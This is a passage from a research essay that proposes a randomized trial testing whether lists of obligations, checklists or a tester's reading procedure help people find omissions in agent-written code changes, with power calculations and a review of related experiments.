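For ordinary features between these extremes, a list of obligations and one reading as a tester are a reasonable start. A second reviewer is worth adding when the prompt was vague, when many parts of the program use the changed code, or when the first reviewer also wrote the prompt. If the second reviewer can take only one perspective, the maintainer's is a sensible choice because it includes files the first reviewer may never open.

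Before anyone spends that time, the reviewer can check whether the change is ready for review. Practitioners in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* made their effort depend on whether the change had a limited scope, evidence beyond passing automated checks, and someone who would answer questions and maintain the code after the merge. If nobody can say what the change was supposed to do, the reviewer should send it back, because the list can't be written without knowing that.

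## Testing whether a technique helps on agent-written changes

There appears to be no published experiment comparing people who reviewed agent-written changes using a checklist, a perspective or any other scenario with people who read them as usual. Searches of preprints up to late 2026 found none, but they could have missed a trial published only in a journal or conference proceedings.

Advice on reviewing AI-generated code is easier to find than evidence that it works. The source list in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) includes a practitioner's checklist for such code. *AIRA* also has a set of checks, but its largest outside test compared code from 135 AI-attributed repositories with code from 279 human ones. It did not compare reviewers who used the checks with reviewers who didn't. Heander and colleagues say that no validated workflow exists for reviewing agents'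 changes to several files.

### The closest experiments

Several experiments tested whether people review code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. The largest, reported in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), had 385 developers review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision to the code. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. They also controlled for whether the revision was correct.

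Developers accepted significantly more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, either on acceptance or on how much complexity mattered. Telling reviewers that an agent wrote a change may therefore do little to help them catch mistakes in it. However, these developers were judging a revision in front of them, which is a different task from noticing that something is missing.

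Two smaller experiments found that telling people a machine wrote the code had some effect. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, told half of 28 developers that a language model had written the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* reports that those who knew checked the code more in some ways and performed better on some measures. It also describes an experiment in which 37 students accepted slightly fewer pull requests labelled as a machine's work, but that machine was an automated repair tool that predates today's agents. Any such effect may fade with use, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a label can become less noticeable in a project where nearly every change carries it.

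### Where people's checking breaks down

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) did not test a reading technique either, but its experiment shows what such a technique would have to improve. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code had a seeded defect that the automated checks didn't catch. The researchers explained in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

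Participants fixed 28 of these 71 silent defects (39%). The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect, since they rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did more than run the compulsory checks, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. They fixed the defect in 26 of the 40 tasks (65%) where they examined a risk that arose from the requirements, and in two of the other 31.

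One task asked for a running total of a member's charges and refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not expose this bug. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero. A reviewer reading as a tester, who has to write a test for every requirement, would probably think of that case.

We still can't use the gap between 65% and 6% to estimate how much a scenario would help, because the people who thought of a relevant test may have been better programmers. In five tasks, participants also produced evidence of the defect without realising what it meant, and a procedure for designing tests wouldn't fix that.

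### Is it the list or the reading?

The scenarios for a diff rely on the list of obligations, so if reviewers given both find more omissions than reviewers given neither, the list alone might explain the improvement.

A list may account for much of a technique's benefit, although the evidence comes from AI judges. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether language models could spot omissions in AI-written clinical notes. The best of eight judge designs caught 8.3% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the complete ones. Scoring each note against a list of facts from the consultation caught 20.9% and wrongly flagged 10.0%. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which had AI reviewers look for planted bugs, acknowledges that one of its experiments was "inadvertently confirming that specifications work".

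A poor list can produce many false alarms. In its original form, the method for clinical notes checked for about 62 facts per consultation that no real note would include, and it wrongly flagged 98.7% of the complete notes. A reviewer with a long list of unconfirmed guesses might raise a similar number of false alarms.

The Python experiment suggests the opposite. Its participants could reopen a task brief containing all the requirements whenever they wanted, yet they left most of the silent defects in place. Having the requirements available was evidently not enough, so the two aids are worth testing separately.

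### A trial with four groups

A team or research group could randomly assign reviewers to four groups. All reviewers would get the same agent-written changes and the task prompt, and would be told that an agent wrote the changes.

| Group | List of obligations | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reading | No | None |
| Usual reading with list | Yes | None |
| Checklist | Yes | A general list of things agents and people leave out |
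| Scenario | Yes | The tester's procedure |

Comparing usual readers who have the list with those who don't gives the effect of the list. Comparing the scenario group with usual readers who have the list gives the effect of the scenario. The checklist group shows whether readers need a procedure or only a reminder of what to look for. The organisers should name the scenario comparison as the main one in advance, because a trial with many comparisons is likely to produce at least one significant result by chance.

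Each reviewer should use only one technique, because practice could inflate the results of the second one, as it may have at NASA. Among the Python programmers, the share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them their first results. A reading technique introduced in the second round would have looked very successful. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) also found learning and order effects when students inspected requirements both with and without ChatGPT.

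Organisers should balance experience across the groups, because in the Python experiment beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. They can do this by sorting reviewers by experience and then assigning them at random within each level. They should also vary the order of the changes, since participants seemed more alert immediately after a visible failure.

### Choosing changes with known omissions

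Natural omissions make better test cases than seeded ones. When researchers seed a defect, they choose something they have already thought of, and removing working code can leave clues, such as a function that nothing calls. An agent that omits translations from the start leaves no such clues. Dissanayake and colleagues also list seeded defects among their study's limitations and recommend studying natural failures in larger repositories.

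To collect natural omissions, the organisers can give an agent real issues from a project's history and keep its first complete attempt at each. Two maintainers then search every attempt for missing work, using the issue, the project's later history and the running program. They need much more time than the reviewers will have. If they relied on old review comments alone, the trial would include only omissions that reviewers already notice.

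Someone who has not seen the agent's code should write the list of obligations. Otherwise, the list will match the omissions exactly, as the tailored security checklist matched the vulnerabilities in the experiment by Braz and colleagues. With an independently written list, the organisers can count omissions that are on the list separately from those that aren't, which also shows whether the list makes readers less likely to look beyond it.

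A workable set might have six changes of around 100 lines, five with two omissions each and one that is complete. The complete change gives a clean measure of false alarms. If the maintainers can't find ten natural omissions, seeded ones can make up the difference, but results for the two kinds should be listed separately.

### Time, grading and compliance

Every reviewer gets the same amount of time, perhaps 20 minutes per change, including any time spent drafting test cases. Otherwise, a technique could appear better only because its reviewers spent longer reading. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that a panel of three personas, apparently AI reviewers, covered 84% of defects in five documents and programs, against 57% for a single review. The panel also had more review sessions, so we can't tell from this result whether the personas helped.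 The people running the trial should record how many minutes each reviewer uses and separately report the time spent writing the lists.

Graders should not know which group a report came from. A phrase such as "my third test case fails" would reveal the group, so someone else should first copy each claim into a standard form. Two graders then decide independently whether the claim describes a known omission. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues required a comment to be in the right position in the code, which wouldn't work for a missing edit to another file. A clear description of what is missing should be enough for omissions.

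Graders also need to separate noticing a problem from acting on it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), one AI model accepted 28 incorrect patches, but it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. Graders need to check false alarms just as carefully. AI reviewers in that study rejected correct patches 27 times, but in 24 cases they had described a real defect, usually one that was also in the official fix. If a reviewer in the trial finds a real omission that the maintainers missed, the graders should add it to the answer key and check every other report for it.

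Testing a technique requires counting the defects reviewers find, even if developers say the comments were useful. According to *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), 78.0% of the comments by Gemini Code Assist, Google's AI reviewer, were useful, but the tool detected only 8.1% of the known defects.

The organisers should keep every reviewer's timestamped notes to check whether scenario readers drafted their tests before opening the diff. A form with required fields is weak evidence that a reviewer followed the technique, because a reviewer in a hurry can type anything. The main analysis should still count all reviewers in their assigned groups, whether or not they followed the technique. People who follow instructions closely may be more careful anyway, so excluding the others could make the technique look better than it is. In online trials, the organisers also need to verify that a person did the review,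 given how many survey responses Heander and colleagues had to discard.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose usual readers with the list find 25% of the omissions, and the scenario raises that to 32%, about the gain that individual readers made on NASA's generic documents in 1995. The trial should have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level if the rise is real. If every chance to find an omission were independent, the number needed in each group would be

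*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ is 0.25 and *p*₂ is 0.32. This gives about 649 defect opportunities per group.

That does not mean 65 reviewers with ten omissions each, because a reviewer who finds one omission is more likely to find another. With *m* omissions per reviewer and a correlation of *ρ* between one reviewer's results, the number has to grow by a factor of

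1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

For ten omissions and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. Each group then needs about 1,233 opportunities, or 123 reviewers.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, but the Python experiment makes it plausible. The published counts imply that, of the 35 people with results for two silent defects, six fixed both, 16 fixed one and 13 fixed neither. These counts give a correlation of about 0.05, or 0.11 after allowing for the improvement between rounds. The true value could be quite different because the sample is so small. If it were 0.2, each group would need about 182 reviewers.

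Adding omissions only modestly reduces the number of reviewers needed. With 20 omissions per reviewer, each group still needs 94 people, and no number of omissions would bring that below 65. The size of the expected gain has a much larger effect on group size.

| Rise in detection rate | Opportunities per group | Reviewers per group, with ten omissions each |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 32% | 649 | About 123 |
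| 25% to 35% | 326 | About 62 |
| 25% to 45% | 86 | About 16 |

Four groups of 123 would require 492 reviewers. At two hours each, they would spend nearly 1,000 hours reading, not counting any training. The experiment by Singh and colleagues had fewer participants. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) lists earlier code-review experiments that had far fewer, and the numbers it gives range from 11 to 183.

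Smaller trials can easily miss a moderate benefit. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues planned for at least 66 participants in three groups, which they considered enough to detect a medium effect. By the usual definitions, detecting a medium effect takes about 159 people, and 66 are enough only for a large one. The lack of a strong overall result in their experiment is therefore weak evidence that guidance doesn't help.

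### What a small team can learn

Six developers are too few for this trial to be useful. With three in each of two groups and ten omissions per person, the margin of error on the difference would be about 30 percentage points, so a seven-point gain would be indistinguishable from a large loss.

A team can find out where its reviews fail by recording, for each omission discovered after a merge, whether the prompt mentioned it, whether it was on the team's list, whether anyone checked for it, and whether someone saw the evidence but misread it. If most omissions were never on a list, the team should improve its lists first. If they were listed but nobody checked for them, the tester's procedure is worth trying.

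A month-long trial would also show how long a scenario takes and whether people keep using it, and it wouldn't need hundreds of reviewers to do so. The team can choose at random which pull requests get the scenario, so that people don't save it for changes that already worry them. Several teams using the same instructions and grading rules could later pool their results. A very large effect, like the one from telling reviewers to focus on security, would be detectable with far fewer people than a gain of seven points.

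### Which results would settle the question

The technique transfers if the scenario group finds clearly more omissions than people who read as usual with the same list and the same amount of time, and if checking any extra false alarms doesn't cancel out the benefit. If the checklist group improves just as much, the result supports reminding reviewers what to look for, but not having them build something from the document.

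If reviewers who read in their usual way instead do much better with the list than without it, and the scenario adds little, that would be an argument for putting the effort into better task descriptions and agreeing on the obligations before the agent starts.

To provide evidence against transfer, a trial must be large enough to rule out a useful gain. With 123 reviewers per group, an observed difference of zero would have a margin of error of about five points either way, which would rule out the seven-point rise but not a rise of three or four. The scenario readers' notes can then be used to check whether they drafted their tests. If they did and still found no more omissions, the procedure itself doesn't work well on these changes. If most of them skipped the drafting, the trial shows that reviewers won't follow the procedure as taught, and a shorter version might still be worth testing.
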